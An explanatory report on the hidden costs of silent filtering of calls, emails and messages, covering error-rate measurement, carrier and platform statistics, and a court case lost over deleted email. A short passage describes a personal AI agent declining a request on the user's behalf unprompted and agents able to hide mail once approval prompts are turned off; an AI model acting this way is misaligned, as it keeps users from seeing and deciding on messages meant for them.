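# Error costs when AI systems silently filter calls, emails and messages

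## What silent filtering is and why its mistakes go unseen

Software usually estimates whether a person wants a call, email or text before that person sees it. Phone companies, mail providers, employers and phone makers run such software. Personal AI agents, which act in a user's accounts on the user's behalf, can now do the same job. If a message scores badly, the software may deliver it with a warning or keep it out of the place where the recipient normally looks.

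Silent filtering means blocking a message without telling the recipient at the time. Messages here include phone calls, and blocking means keeping a message out of the recipient's normal view by any method, such as deleting it or moving it to a junk folder. Most people want much of this filtering because they would otherwise have to read all their spam, but it becomes a problem when it blocks messages they wanted.

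### One call and one email

Suppose a clinic has to move a patient's appointment a day earlier. A receptionist phones from a number the patient hasn't saved, gets no answer, and sends an email instead.

The call first reaches the patient's phone company, which can block it or connect it with a label such as "spam risk". The company may do so because the number is on a fixed list or because the calling pattern looks suspicious (analytics-based blocking). For example, a clinic that makes two hundred short calls in a morning can look like a robocaller. If the call is connected, the handset can ring, stay quiet or answer the call itself. The network and handset sometimes work together. Apple's *Block or avoid unwanted calls on iPhone*, written for an earlier version of the iPhone's software, describes a setting that silences calls the carrier has identified as potential spam or fraud and sends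 them to voicemail. A patient looking for a missing call may therefore have to ask both the carrier and Apple.

The email passes through more filters. The patient's mail provider can reject it, or accept it and file it as junk. If the clinic has a work email address on record, the employer's rules apply next. The mail program then sorts whatever is left, and an agent with access to the mailbox may omit the clinic's email from its summary of the morning's mail.

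The email has to get past every one of these filters. If five filters in a row each stopped 0.2% of wanted messages, and their mistakes all fell on different messages, the chain would stop about 1%. Real filters probably make some of their mistakes on the same messages, because a sender unfamiliar to one is unfamiliar to all. Still, an operator that measures only its own filter will understate what the recipient loses.

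Filters can also remove messages after they have been delivered. In Microsoft Teams, a workplace chat service, a feature called zero-hour auto purge removes a chat message and quarantines it once the system detects it as potentially malicious. Microsoft does not support quarantine notifications for these messages.

### What a filter can do to a message

The table runs roughly from the mildest action to the most severe.

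| Action | What happens | Can the recipient find out? | Can the sender find out? | Can anyone recover the message? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | The message arrives with a warning | Yes, at once | Usually not | No need; it arrived |
| Ask the sender to explain | An automated voice questions the caller before the phone rings | Usually, from the screen or the call list | Yes, the caller hears the question | Yes, if the caller answers it |
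| Silence | The phone does not ring and the call goes to voicemail | Later, from the call list | Not directly; it resembles an unanswered call | Yes, by voicemail or calling back |
| Junk folder | The message goes to a folder the recipient seldom opens | Only by looking there | No | Yes, until the folder empties |
| Quarantine | The message goes to a store that an administrator controls | Sometimes | Usually not | Until it expires, sometimes only by an administrator |
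| Reject | The network or mail server refuses the message | Usually not | Often, from an error notice or a failed call | No, though the sender can try another route |
| Delete | The system accepts the message and discards it | No | No | No |

Labeling a call or questioning the caller does not by itself block the call. Samsung's *Block spam calls with Smart Call on your Galaxy phone* describes scam detection that sounds a tone or vibrates when a call matches known scam patterns. The person remains free to keep talking. Questioning callers can still stop wanted calls from getting through, however. On an iPhone, the caller hears an automated request for a name and a reason, then waits on hold while the phone transcribes the reply, according to MacRumors' *Get Your iPhone to Ask Callers Who They Are Before You Answer*. Some callers will hang up at that point, including some the owner wanted to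 hear from.

Quarantine hides some messages more completely than others. In Microsoft's mail service for organizations, recipients can by default view and release messages that the service quarantined as bulk mail, spam or ordinary phishing (mail that tries to trick people into giving up passwords or money). Only administrators can see messages that it quarantined as high-confidence phishing or malware, or that an employer's own mail rule sent there. Recipients get notices about their quarantined mail if an administrator has set them up; otherwise they have to check a separate website. Nobody can recover a message after its expiry date.

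Deletion is worse than rejection, even though neither leaves the recipient anything to open. A refused email normally produces an error notice, so the receptionist can phone the patient again, but after a deletion the receptionist believes the patient knows. Tom Fawcett, then at Hewlett-Packard, made this point about permanently deleted mail in *"In vivo" spam filtering*, an early paper for data-mining researchers. Fawcett wrote that a possibly important message has gone "without a trace", and that a low-priority folder someone later scans is much more tolerable.

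That tolerance depends on timing, which the table can't show. The clinic's email may stay in the junk folder for weeks, but if the new appointment was on Thursday, the email is useless after that day.

### What is in use in late 2026

Call screening is now an ordinary smartphone feature. *Make unknown callers explain why they're calling* (Knutsson, 2026) covers it on iPhones, Google's Pixel phones and Samsung's Galaxy phones. The owner has to switch it on in all three cases, as far as the makers' instructions and the press guides show.

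An iPhone has three settings for calls from numbers outside the owner's contacts. With "Never", the phone rings as usual. With "Ask Reason for Calling", the phone questions the caller first, and "Silence" sends the call straight to voicemail. Apple's *Manage unknown callers on iPhone* doesn't list a default, but a guide in Sentinel Colorado, published the month after call screening came out with iOS 26, includes steps for turning it on. Separate filters move missed calls from unknown numbers, and calls marked as spam, into their own lists behind a Filter button. Call screening turns off for 24 hours after the owner calls emergency services, presumably so that they can call back.

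The older "Silence" option keeps spam quiet, but it also hides legitimate calls from strangers, a drawback that 9to5Mac's *iOS 26’s new Phone app has a feature* criticizes. Those calls stay in the Recents list, but an owner who has learned to ignore unfamiliar numbers may not look for them there.

Google says Call Screen on Pixel phones "isn't switched on by default". Once the owner turns on automatic screening, the phone shows a silent notification and its assistant asks who is calling and why. If the assistant classifies the call as spam, the phone hangs up. Otherwise it rings and displays the caller's answer. Google's *Screen your calls before you answer them*, in a version from 2024, adds that the phone saves a transcript of every screened call and does not screen saved contacts. The software therefore rejects some calls by itself, but the owner can discover a mistake by reading the transcript.

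According to Samsung, Galaxy phones have one setting that enables call screening and another, "Auto screen calls", that automatically screens suspected spam, phishing or unknown callers. The owner can read the conversation afterwards in the list of recent calls. If that list shows missed calls the owner didn't notice at the time, Samsung says the AI may have answered a call from an unregistered number and the caller hung up.

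Mail is different because the filter comes with the account. Nobody has to opt in to a junk folder, and Microsoft's quarantine exists in every organization that uses its cloud mailboxes. Other features sort messages that aren't spam. Gmail has long put promotional mail under its own tab, and Apple's optional Reduce Interruptions setting holds back notifications that its software ranks as unimportant. AI summaries go further. Since October 27, 2026, ChatGPT users have been able to connect an iCloud mailbox to find emails and "catch up on your inbox", according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*. An email that the summary omits is still in the inbox, but for someone who normally reads only the summary, the omission amounts to a block.

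OpenAI launched Dots, always-on agents inside ChatGPT, on September 29, 2026. On December 2 it extended them to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide and enabled them by default for ChatGPT Enterprise, its plan for large organizations (*Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*). OpenAI's description gives no indication that this setting makes them filter mail. The user connects the apps that a dot needs and defines what it may do on its own. In *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (2026), Jeff Reynar of the software company this+that, quoting OpenAI's launch material, reports that a dot without a task reads connected apps with read-only tools. Those tools cannot move or delete an email, so this background activity does not block messages. Texting with a dot also does not give it access to the user's other text conversations.

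*OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) presents Meta's agent, Muse, as the main rival. *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026), which summarizes reporting by the technology newsletter Platformer, describes Muse as a free consumer agent that Meta plans to fund by taking a cut of transactions. Nothing in that description suggests that Muse filters mail.

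However, a user could easily turn an agent into a silent filter. ChatGPT asks Gmail users for a permission that covers reading, composing and sending mail, as Notebookcheck points out. The same permission lets an app change a message's labels, and removing the inbox label archives the message. According to OpenAI's *Google app for ChatGPT data controls FAQ*, eligible users can also set up a task that runs whenever new mail arrives and picks out messages by sender or subject. It is mostly the approval prompt that prevents this filtering from being silent. ChatGPT may ask before it acts in a connected account, and a user who has to approve an action learns about the message behind it. In some cases, though, the user can stop the prompts for supported actions by choosing "Always allow", as OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* explains.

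When Platformer's Casey Newton tested Dots, his dot declined a radio show's request because it clashed with his schedule. That was probably the right answer, but someone who lets an agent decline such requests unprompted might never hear about the one worth moving a meeting for. In advice on data safety in *ChatGPT agent*, OpenAI tells users to avoid open-ended instructions such as "Check my email and handle everything."

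### Two kinds of mistake and two rates

A filter can block a message the recipient wanted, which is called a wrongly blocked message, or false positive ("positive" because the test for spam came out positive). It can also deliver a message the recipient did not want, which is called a missed unwanted message, or false negative.

Take a service that handles 1,000,000 messages a day. The figures are invented, and measured ones come in the next section.

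| | Blocked | Delivered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted | 1,200 | 598,800 | 600,000 |
| Unwanted | 392,000 | 8,000 | 400,000 |
| Total | 393,200 | 606,800 | 1,000,000 |

The false-positive rate is the number of wrongly blocked messages divided by the number of wanted messages, here 1,200 / 600,000, or 0.2%. A sender or recipient can use it to judge how likely a wanted message is to disappear. The share of blocked messages that were wanted is 1,200 / 393,200, or about 0.3%. Someone deciding whether to read the junk folder can use this figure, which means that about one message in 328 there is wanted.

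The two rates are close in this example, which makes them easy to confuse, but they can diverge without any change in the filter. Fawcett cites a month-long trial in which spam made up anywhere from 32% to 90% of one person's daily mail. At both extremes, the example's filter would have the same false-positive rate, blocking 0.2% of wanted messages, and would still block 98% of unwanted ones. But the wanted share of blocked messages would fall from about 0.43% at the low extreme to 0.02% at the high one. An operator who reports only this second rate can seem to improve nearly twentyfold just because spam has become a larger share of the mail.

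Overall accuracy is an even worse measure. The service in the example classifies 99.08% of messages correctly. A filter that blocked no wanted messages but let 9,200 unwanted ones through would be just as accurate, and most people would much rather have it. Fawcett calls judging a spam filter by accuracy "unrealistic and misleading" because it counts both kinds of mistake as equally bad.

If a filter blocks 0.2% of wanted messages, a user who gets 20 of them a day loses about 15 of 7,300 a year. If that user's mail has the same mix as the service's, those 15 are among nearly 4,800 blocked messages. About 97 unwanted messages get through in the same year.

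### Why spam draws complaints and lost mail does not

The user sees all 97 of those in the inbox, where each is mildly annoying and has a button for reporting it. The 15 lost messages leave no sign on the screen, so the user learns of one only if they were expecting it, if they search the junk folder, or if the sender gets in touch some other way to ask why there was no reply.

This feedback is one-sided because the operator learns the truth about messages it delivered and hardly ever about messages it blocked. (A later section covers the theory and ways around the problem.) This badly distorts the operator's view of the filter's mistakes even when users are fairly diligent. Suppose that users of the example service report a quarter of the unwanted messages the filter misses, and find and report one in fifty of the wrongly blocked messages. The operator then receives 2,000 complaints a day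 about spam and 24 about lost mail. Wrong blocks make up about 1% of the complaints but 13% of the actual mistakes. If the operator responds by making the filter stricter, spam complaints will fall and complaints about lost mail will barely grow, so the filter will appear to have improved by the only numbers the operator has.

Public statistics also tend to capture the unwanted calls that get through. Britain's Information Commissioner's Office, which takes complaints about nuisance calls, received 3,684 about automated calls in September 2026, up from 1,374 in July. Morgan, in *How to screen calls on your iPhone, Android phone and landline*, quotes its head of investigations calling the figures probably "just the tip of the iceberg", since many calls go unreported. That is surely true, but these are complaints about calls that people received. A patient can't complain about a clinic's call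 that was silently blocked, because they don't know the clinic rang.

When a recipient rescues a message from a junk folder or quarantine, the operator learns about one mistake. This evidence is patchy because it depends on who bothers to look, a chore that filtering was meant to remove. Fawcett reports an argument from Ken Schneider, chief technology officer of the mail-filtering company BrightMail, that blocking even a little legitimate mail defeats the purpose of filtering, since users then have to go through the spam folder anyway.

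Under Microsoft's defaults, recipients also can't see messages marked as high-confidence phishing, though they can check mail that the filter flagged with less confidence. There may be good security reasons for this, since some people would release dangerous messages and click on the links. But when a high-confidence verdict is wrong, the person best placed to recognize the mistake can't see the message. To recognize the mistake, an administrator looking at the clinic's email in quarantine would have to know that this employee had an appointment.

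## Published error rates and what they leave out

Someone outside a filter can measure its mistakes by sending messages through it and checking which ones arrive. Agarwal, Padmanabhan and Joseph (2007) did this for email in *Addressing Email Loss with SureMail*. Their results are about twenty years old and filters have changed a lot since, but the study started with a known number of wanted messages, a count that most published error rates lack.

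### Sending email and counting what arrives

The researchers, from Microsoft and the University of California, Berkeley, obtained 46 accounts on 22 email domains in five countries. Universities, free and paid mail providers and one private corporation ran the domains. A program repeatedly picked a sender, a recipient and one of 1,266 emails at random, and added an attachment 30% of the time. The emails were real business messages from the energy company Enron, made public during legal proceedings. The researchers then compared everything in the inboxes and junk folders with their record of what they had sent.

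The study counted an email as silently lost if it reached neither the inbox nor the junk folder and the sender got no error notice. This definition is narrower than silent filtering because it excludes email in the junk folder. It mostly covers mail that some system accepted and then threw away.

| | Nov 2005 – Jan 2006 | Jan – Feb 2006 | Sep – Oct 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails sent | 138,944 | 19,435 | 203,454 |
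| Emails lost | 2,530 | 653 | 3,648 |
| Error notices received | 982 | 406 | 1,216 |
| Losses between accounts that could never reach each other | 565 | 70 | 363 |
| Silent loss rate | 0.71% | 0.91% | 1.02% |

In the last experiment, 3,648 emails were lost. Excluding those that produced error notices and those sent between unreachable pairs leaves 2,069, or 1.02% of all emails sent. At that rate, someone who sends 30 emails a day would lose more than three days' worth of mail a year, with no sign that anything had gone wrong.

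The test conditions made the filters less likely to lose email than they would be in ordinary use. Wherever a provider allowed it, the researchers switched off junk filtering or put all 46 addresses on an approved list. All the accounts had also exchanged mail before, so the results don't cover a first email from a stranger, such as the clinic's receptionist, which is probably lost more often. On the other hand, some of the Enron emails looked a lot like spam. Most of the emails with loss rates above 10% contained business proposals, stock details or news about Enron.

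The average also doesn't show how widely losses varied between accounts. Counting all losses, silent or not, two accounts at Columbia University's computer science department lost about 8% of the mail sent to them, and two at a Massachusetts Institute of Technology lab lost none. At one paid provider, one account lost nothing and the other lost 20%. Emails with a web page (HTML file) attached went missing more often, at 3.5% to 4.5%, compared with 1.6% for emails with no attachment.

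To find out how much of this was due to spam filtering, the researchers got special access to four accounts at Microsoft's msn.com. Two ordinary accounts lost 3.25% and 3.02% of their mail. On the other two, the content filters tagged suspicious emails instead of discarding them, and the losses fell to 0.37% and 0.41%. If the filters had discarded the tagged emails as usual, those losses would have been 3.00% and 3.15%, with content filtering causing about 87% of them. Other filters, such as lists of banned network addresses, or technical faults may explain the rest.

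These results cover only one provider, but they give a false-positive rate with a known denominator because the researchers sent all the emails themselves. The filters tagged 1,034 of 38,512 emails, or about 2.7%, compared with 0.2% for the invented service in the previous section.

The researchers designed SureMail to tell recipients about missing mail. Whenever someone sends an email, their software also sends a 64-byte notification containing a kind of fingerprint of the message. If the notification arrives but the email doesn't, the recipient's software waits a while, then reports that an email from that sender is missing. The recipient can then phone or write to ask for it.

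Spammers could send fake notifications, so SureMail accepts one only from a sender whose mail the recipient has answered before, on the assumption that people rarely reply to spam. The two people's software sets up a shared secret during that earlier exchange and later uses it to check that a notification is genuine. SureMail can also accept a notification from a first-time sender if someone who has corresponded with both people introduces the sender.

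Notifications can be sent in two ways. Each new email can carry the identifiers of the last few, so the recipient can tell if one is missing. This adds little overhead but is slow if two people seldom write to each other. Notifications can also be posted to a separate storage service on the web. When the researchers tried this with 207,752 notifications, only five went missing. They suggested waiting about ten hours before posting one, because a reply in the meantime would prove that the email had arrived.

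Agarwal and colleagues built a prototype of SureMail and noted that treating junk-folder mail as lost would be a trivial change. With that change, SureMail would make much silent filtering visible. But both the sender and the recipient have to run the software, and it doesn't help strangers who have no contact in common with the recipient, though they are probably the people filters misjudge most often.

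### Why blockers and callers report such different rates

The best-known figures for phone calls come from a dispute between the companies that block calls and the businesses that make them. In 2019 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US communications regulator, allowed phone companies to block suspicious calls by default. It also told its staff to study the results, which they did in the *Report on Call Blocking* of June 2020. *Plenty of Call Blocking Apps, but Few Inter-Telco Calls Authenticated by STIR/SHAKEN*, an article on the trade news site Commsrisk, quotes the main estimates.

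| Source of the figure | Figure | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| TNS, which rates calls for phone companies | 0.2% | Calls it rated that turned out to be false positives, "based on customer feedback" |
| Nomorobo, a call-blocking company | 0.03% to 0.21% | Monthly false-positive rate on landlines, 2019 to January 2020 |
| AT&T | Far below 1% | Its own estimate of its false-positive rate |
| First Orion, which also rates calls | A fraction of 1% | Both kinds of mistake, out of all calls analyzed |
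| ACA International, a debt collectors' trade group | 21% | Lawful calls blocked in a study by the firm Number Sentry |
| Encore, a debt collector | 45% | Calling numbers labeled severe or high risk |

The highest of these figures is more than a thousand times the lowest. They could all be reported honestly and still differ this much, because they measure different things.

Sources disagree about which calls the published error rates are a percentage of. FCC staff reported TNS's 0.2% error rate as a share of the calls TNS had rated. *Robocall blocking report reply comments*, a summary by TransNexus, which sells call-blocking software, gives it as a share of calls from high-risk numbers. Lawyers at Faegre Drinker, writing on JD Supra, applied the low estimates to blocked calls. On that reading, 0.2% of the nearly 800 million calls that another company, Hiya, blocked in 2019 would be about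 1.6 million mistakes. TransNexus' *FCC issues staff report on robocall blocking tools* describes the blockers' estimates as shares of all analyzed calls, which would mean even more mistakes.

In the running example, the 1,200 wrongly blocked messages are 0.12% of all messages, 0.2% of wanted messages and 0.31% of blocked messages. An operator could truthfully report the smallest figure, but the choice of denominator changes the rate by a factor of less than three, so it can't explain much of the gap.

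Which callers are counted matters far more. The blockers averaged over everybody's calls, while ACA International (2020) cited a study of debt collectors' calls only. Suppose that 6,000 of the example's 600,000 wanted messages come from one kind of sender, and that the filter blocks 20% of those and no other wanted message. It then blocks 1,200 wanted messages, so those senders can truthfully report a 20% error rate while the operator truthfully reports 0.2%. A filter can therefore have a very low average error rate and still be nearly useless for some legitimate callers, such as the credit unions whose fraud alerts are discussed in the next section.

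However, the recipient may not have wanted a debt collector's call, even if it was lawful. Many people who owe money would be happy never to hear from a collector, even if answering would be better for them. The 21% is a share of lawful calls, so it isn't a false-positive rate in the sense used here, and the true rate for these calls could be much lower. Encore's point that all its callers had consent to call has the same weakness, since a person can consent in a contract and still not want the call.

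Encore's 45% is further from a blocking rate because it measures labeled phone numbers instead of blocked calls. A call labeled as risky still rings. In the Number Sentry study, phone companies labeled about a quarter of the calls they didn't block, and Number Sentry judged about 24% of those labels to be wrong. That is roughly 5 mislabeled calls in every 100 made, in addition to the 21 blocked.

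The study is also smaller than it looks. Its more than 220,000 calls over three weeks came from only 561 numbers, or about 390 calls each on average. A blocker that distrusts a number will probably stop most of its calls, so the result depends on a few hundred judgments about numbers. Those judgments also change over time, and according to ACA International, 12.6% of numbers switched labeled or blocked status each month. ACA International separately reported that one member had about 39% of its outbound calls blocked in the fall of 2019, a higher rate than the study's average, with 97,006 blocked in a single week.

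FCC staff noted that the blocking in the Number Sentry study may have been consistent with options that customers had chosen, and that some calls counted as blocked may have gone to voicemail because people don't answer unfamiliar numbers. To the caller, these cases look much the same as mistaken blocking. To tell them apart, researchers would need to know each recipient's settings. Even the settings wouldn't fully show what the recipient wanted, since someone who turned on "block spam" presumably didn't intend to block calls from their bank.

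Both sides had reasons to favor their own numbers. Phone companies wanted a "safe harbor", or protection from liability when they block a lawful call by mistake, and AT&T said this would let it go after illegal calls more aggressively. ACA International wanted the FCC to refuse the safe harbor and withdraw the 2019 ruling. Neither side had to use a common measure. In TransNexus' *Industry comments for robocall blocking report*, First Orion warns against comparing unlike figures when there are no standards for collecting the data, and the wireless industry's trade group asks the FCC to define the terms.

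These figures are now more than six years old, and the FCC's second report did little to replace them. It came out in June 2021 and drew on comments from 28 parties, according to tlp.law's *FCC Releases Second Call Blocking Report* (2021). The FCC's announcement, as reprinted by Hutch Post (2021), says that companies "report few false positives". Law Street Media's *FCC Releases Second Annual Consumer-Oriented Robocalling Report* changed "few" to "fewer", which would mean that false positives had declined. Neither summary gives a rate. For the 2021 report, the FCC had asked the companies how they measured the effectiveness of their own tools.

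### How complaints shrink the error rate

The blockers' low figures are based at least partly on complaints. TNS said so explicitly, and T-Mobile told the FCC that measuring accuracy relies heavily on customer input. Sprint explained that carriers rely on customers because they can't tell whether a customer agreed to receive a call, or whether a legal call is unwanted.

AT&T made it easier to complain than most companies did, by playing blocked callers a recording with a phone number to ring if the block was a mistake. From the time the recording began until early 2020, AT&T received complaints about roughly 30 telephone numbers and judged 27 of them unsubstantiated. The low count could mean that AT&T made very few mistakes, and its investigators did check numbers before blocking them, partly by calling them. It could also mean that nobody heard the recording because an automated system dialed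 the call, or that staff gave up without complaining.

The collection agency Americollect told the FCC that Nomorobo accepted reports of wrongly blocked calls only from callers with paid accounts. If so, that policy could have kept complaints down regardless of how well Nomorobo's filter worked.

In the running example, people report only 2% of the wrongly blocked messages, or 24 a day. An operator that divides those 24 reports by its 600,000 wanted messages infers a false-positive rate of 0.004%, a fiftieth of the true rate.

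| Share of wrong blocks reported | Confirmed complaints a day | False-positive rate the operator infers |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,200 | 0.2% |
| 10% | 120 | 0.02% |
| 2% | 24 | 0.004% |
| 2%, with the operator accepting one complaint in ten | 2.4 | 0.0004% |

The filter is identical in every row. An operator who knew that people reported exactly 2% of mistakes could multiply the number of reports by fifty to get the total, but working out that percentage would require already knowing the total. The reporting rate would also vary by kind of message, since people are far more likely to report a missing password-reset email than a missing job offer they weren't expecting.

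Complaints can still prove that a filter is worse than its operator says. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026) shows this for social media posts that a platform removes and then restores after an appeal. (All three authors work at Meta, and this Agarwal is not the one who worked on SureMail.) Suppose a platform reverses R removals, and a share ε of those removals were not mistakes but were reversed anyway, perhaps out of goodwill. The number of wrong removals is then at least (1 − ε) × R. This is true whoever chooses to appeal, because wrong removals that nobody appeals can only add to the total.

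In one illustration, a platform that has promised to get no more than 3% of its removals wrong removes a million items and later reverses 47,000 of those removals. If every reversal was justified, at least 4.7% of the removals were wrong. The platform has therefore missed its target unless about 36.2% or more of the reversals were themselves mistaken. This calculation requires only the platform's own records, not a sample or survey, as long as the reversals and removals belong to the same set of decisions.

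A low count of confirmed complaints proves nothing under this check, and silent filters produce very low counts. Suppose the example's operator promises that at most 0.1% of blocked messages will be wanted ones, but the real figure is 0.31%, about three times the limit. Showing this would take 394 confirmed complaints a day, and the operator gets 24. The paper makes a similar point about removals, saying that if too few can be appealed, the check can't detect a missed target however bad the decisions are. It also says that a platform can keep the check from detecting a missed target by granting fewer appeals.

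### Error rates under Europe's Digital Services Act

Social media platforms have to publish more than phone companies did. Article 15 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online services to report indicators of their automated moderation's accuracy and possible error rate. Since July 2025 they have had to use a common template that includes accuracy, precision and recall. Precision is the share of removed items that broke the rules, and recall is the share of rule-breaking items that the system removed. The first reports in this format were due by the end of February 2026, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026).

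*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collects the figures that eight platforms gave for the second half of 2025. The last column below is 100% minus precision, which is the share of removals that were wrong. It corresponds to the share of blocked messages that were wanted.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Wrong share of removals |
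|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | 4% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | 3% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | 2% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | 4% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | 6% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | 2.4% |
| X | 98.84% | 99.8% | 98.65% | 0.2% |
| YouTube, users' posts | 98.92% | 86.35% | 0.15% | 13.65% |
| YouTube, ads | 97.7% | 96.27% | 99.96% | 3.73% |

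It would be easy to read this as a ranking with X at the top and YouTube at the bottom, but the figures can't bear that. None of the three measures is a false-positive rate, which here would be the share of acceptable posts that a platform removed. It is possible to calculate one, though, if all three measures describe the same set of decisions. Write A for accuracy, P for precision, R for recall and v for the share of items in the set that broke the rules:

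v = (1 − A) / [(1 − R) + R(1 − P)/P]

false-positive rate = v × R(1 − P) / [P(1 − v)]

The numerator of the first fraction is the share of all decisions that were wrong. The denominator is the number of mistakes per rule-breaking item, counting both the rule-breaking items the system missed and the acceptable posts it removed.

TikTok's figures imply that about 96% of the items broke the rules and that the system removed more than half of the acceptable ones. TikTok surely doesn't remove half of all acceptable videos, so probably either its figures describe items already flagged as suspicious or the three measures come from different sets. X's figures imply that about three quarters of the items broke the rules, which also can't be true of ordinary posts. Users can't use a false-positive rate from such a pool, about 0.6% in X's case, to estimate how likely an ordinary post is to disappear.

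YouTube's figures for users' posts have the opposite problem. They imply that only about 1% of items broke the rules and that the automated system caught almost none of those. A system that removed nothing would also score 98.92% for accuracy. Fawcett raised this problem with accuracy long ago, and it now affects figures reported in an official template.

Snapchat reported 94% precision, 95% recall and 84% accuracy, but these figures can't all describe the same set of decisions. With that precision and recall, accuracy would be at least about 89%, even allowing for rounding. There may be an innocent explanation, such as averaging each measure separately across countries, but readers can't use the figures to work out how many acceptable posts Snapchat removed.

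Readers can't compare the platforms properly without knowing how each one calculated its numbers. The template requires a description of the method, but the law doesn't define "accuracy". Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison find that the law permits three approaches. A platform can have people check a random sample of removals, which costs money but gives an estimate that doesn't depend on who complains. It can describe its accuracy in words, which leaves nothing to test. Or it can report the share of decisions that were never overturned, which costs almost nothing because the records already exist. Under that last approach, the error rate again depends on complaints, and a platform can improve its score by rejecting more appeals.

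Readers can't tell from a percentage alone which approach a platform took. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) found that many platforms failed to explain clearly how they compiled the statistics in their earlier reports. X's 0.2% and YouTube's 13.65% may have been produced in quite different ways, so readers can't conclude from them that X's removals are nearly seventy times more reliable.

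Even the number of removals is uncertain. Platforms must also send a record of each moderation decision to a public EU database. Trujillo and colleagues found that YouTube's report listed about 30 million removals made on its own initiative under its terms of service, while the database listed 170,000. The two counts were close for Facebook, Instagram and Pinterest. The template also includes results for each of the EU's 24 official languages, which would show whether a system works worse in Maltese than in English. Only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24, and X covered seven.

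Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission reported on implementation of user speech rights* reports 165 million appeals against these removals over two years, 30% of which led to a reversal. That rate can't be applied to all removals, because people who appeal are more likely than others to have a good case. The roughly 50 million reversals are closer to a minimum count of mistakes, though some may have been made out of goodwill or because of new evidence. Platforms could receive that many appeals because their users can usually see that a post has been removed or an account closed, unlike the recipient of a silently blocked email.

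Newer reports, covering January to June 2026, were due by the end of August, according to the calendar in Creatives Unite's *Tech Giants File Transparency Reports Under New DSA Rules*. Anyone setting a target from the figures above should check the newer reports first.

### Reading a test score for a new filter

A company selling a new filter may offer a score on a fixed collection of messages instead of a rate from live traffic. The total number of messages is then known, as it was in the SureMail test, but the score depends heavily on which messages were included. In the SureMail test, losses ranged from zero to 20% depending on the account, and some emails were lost several times as often as others. A collection with few invoices, automated notices or first emails from strangers will make almost any filter look safe. Public collections such as the Enron emails pose an extra problem for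 filters built on language models, which may have been trained on the same messages.

The number of wanted messages in the test also matters. If a filter blocks none of 1,000 wanted messages, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 0.3% at the usual 95% confidence level (the rule of thumb is three divided by the number of messages). That is worse than the 0.2% filter in the running example. Showing with the same confidence that a filter's rate is below 0.02% would take about 15,000 wanted messages with no mistakes, and those messages would have to resemble the mail its users actually get.

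## What each kind of mistake costs, and who pays

An error rate isn't enough to decide how strict a filter should be, because a lost newsletter and a lost court order each count as one mistake. To weigh wrongly blocked messages against missed spam, an operator has to estimate how much harm each causes.

### Pricing a wrongly blocked message

The expected cost of a wrong block is the product of three estimates:

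cost of a wrong block = p × h × q

Here p is the chance that the message mattered, meaning the recipient would have acted differently after seeing it. The harm, h, is what the recipient and sender together lose if a message that mattered arrives late or never. The last term, q, is the chance that the recipient won't get the news another way in time.

Suppose that 30% of messages from the clinic in the first section require the patient to do something, that a missed appointment costs the patient and the clinic a combined $200, and that 25% of the time nothing else reaches the patient. Wrongly blocking one of the clinic's messages then costs $15 on average (0.3 × $200 × 0.25).

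The harm depends on what the filter does with the message. If the clinic's email goes to a junk folder and the patient finds it in time in 40% of cases, the average harm falls to $120 and the price to $9. If the filter deletes the email, the price stays at $15.

It is easy to set q too low. A second call from the same number will probably go through the same filter, so it hardly counts as another channel. A sender who doesn't know about the block also has no reason to try again.

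Most wrong blocks cost almost nothing, but a few cost a great deal. Suppose that of 1,000 wrongly blocked messages, 950 cost nothing, 49 cost $20 each, and one costs $50,000. The average is about $51, but a single message accounts for 98% of the total. An operator who checked a random 300 of them would have a 70% chance of missing that message and concluding that wrong blocks cost about a dollar each on average.

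### A missed court order

*Emerald Coast Utilities Authority v. Bear Marcus Pointe, LLC* (Florida District Court of Appeal, 2017) concerns one of those rare expensive messages. In March 2014 a trial court ordered the utility to pay the other side's legal fees in a dispute over the compulsory purchase of land. The court clerk emailed the order to the utility's lawyers, Odom & Barlow, on March 20. The firm said it received no copy until the deadline to appeal had passed. In May it asked the court to cancel and reissue the order so that the utility could still appeal.

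Since 2011, the firm's mail server had permanently deleted email it classified as spam, without alerting the recipient. The firm's IT consultant, William Hankins, had warned against this setting because the server's built-in filter was very unreliable and could catch legitimate mail. He thought an outside filtering service would be better, but Richard Barlow, one of the firm's lawyers, didn't want to spend the money.

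Nobody proved that the filter deleted the order. The clerk's records showed that the firm's server had accepted the email without an error, and Hankins thought the server might then have deleted it as spam. The firm couldn't check, because it had no backups and had configured the server to keep no logs to save disk space.

The appeal court ruled against the utility. It treated the server's acceptance of the email like putting a paper copy in a mailbox. It also held that the trial court could find a "conscious decision to use a defective email system without any safeguards or oversight", which could not count as excusable neglect. The court cited two federal cases in which lawyers also lost after blaming a spam filter or mail settings for a missed court notice.

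The firm could have made q very small with little effort. A paralegal for the other side checked the court's website every three weeks, and the appeal court said the same routine would have alerted Odom & Barlow in time. Barlow had also refused to join the other side in asking for a conference to make sure the case hadn't been overlooked.

LMICK's *Failure to Risk Manage Spam Email Costs Firm Opportunity to Appeal*, published by a lawyers' insurance company, puts the fees at up to $1,000,000. The utility's loss was smaller, because it lost only the chance to appeal. If an appeal had a 20% chance of halving a $1,000,000 bill, that chance was worth $100,000. This would still pay for more than 80 years of the online backup Hankins recommended in 2015, which cost roughly $700 to $1,200 a year. The order had already gone missing by then, and the firm turned down the backup too.

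The Law for Lawyers Today, a legal ethics blog, said the filter deleted caught mail after 30 days. The final opinion doesn't mention this delay. The difference matters because a month in a junk folder would have given the lawyers a chance to find the order.

### Blocked calls from credit unions and hospitals

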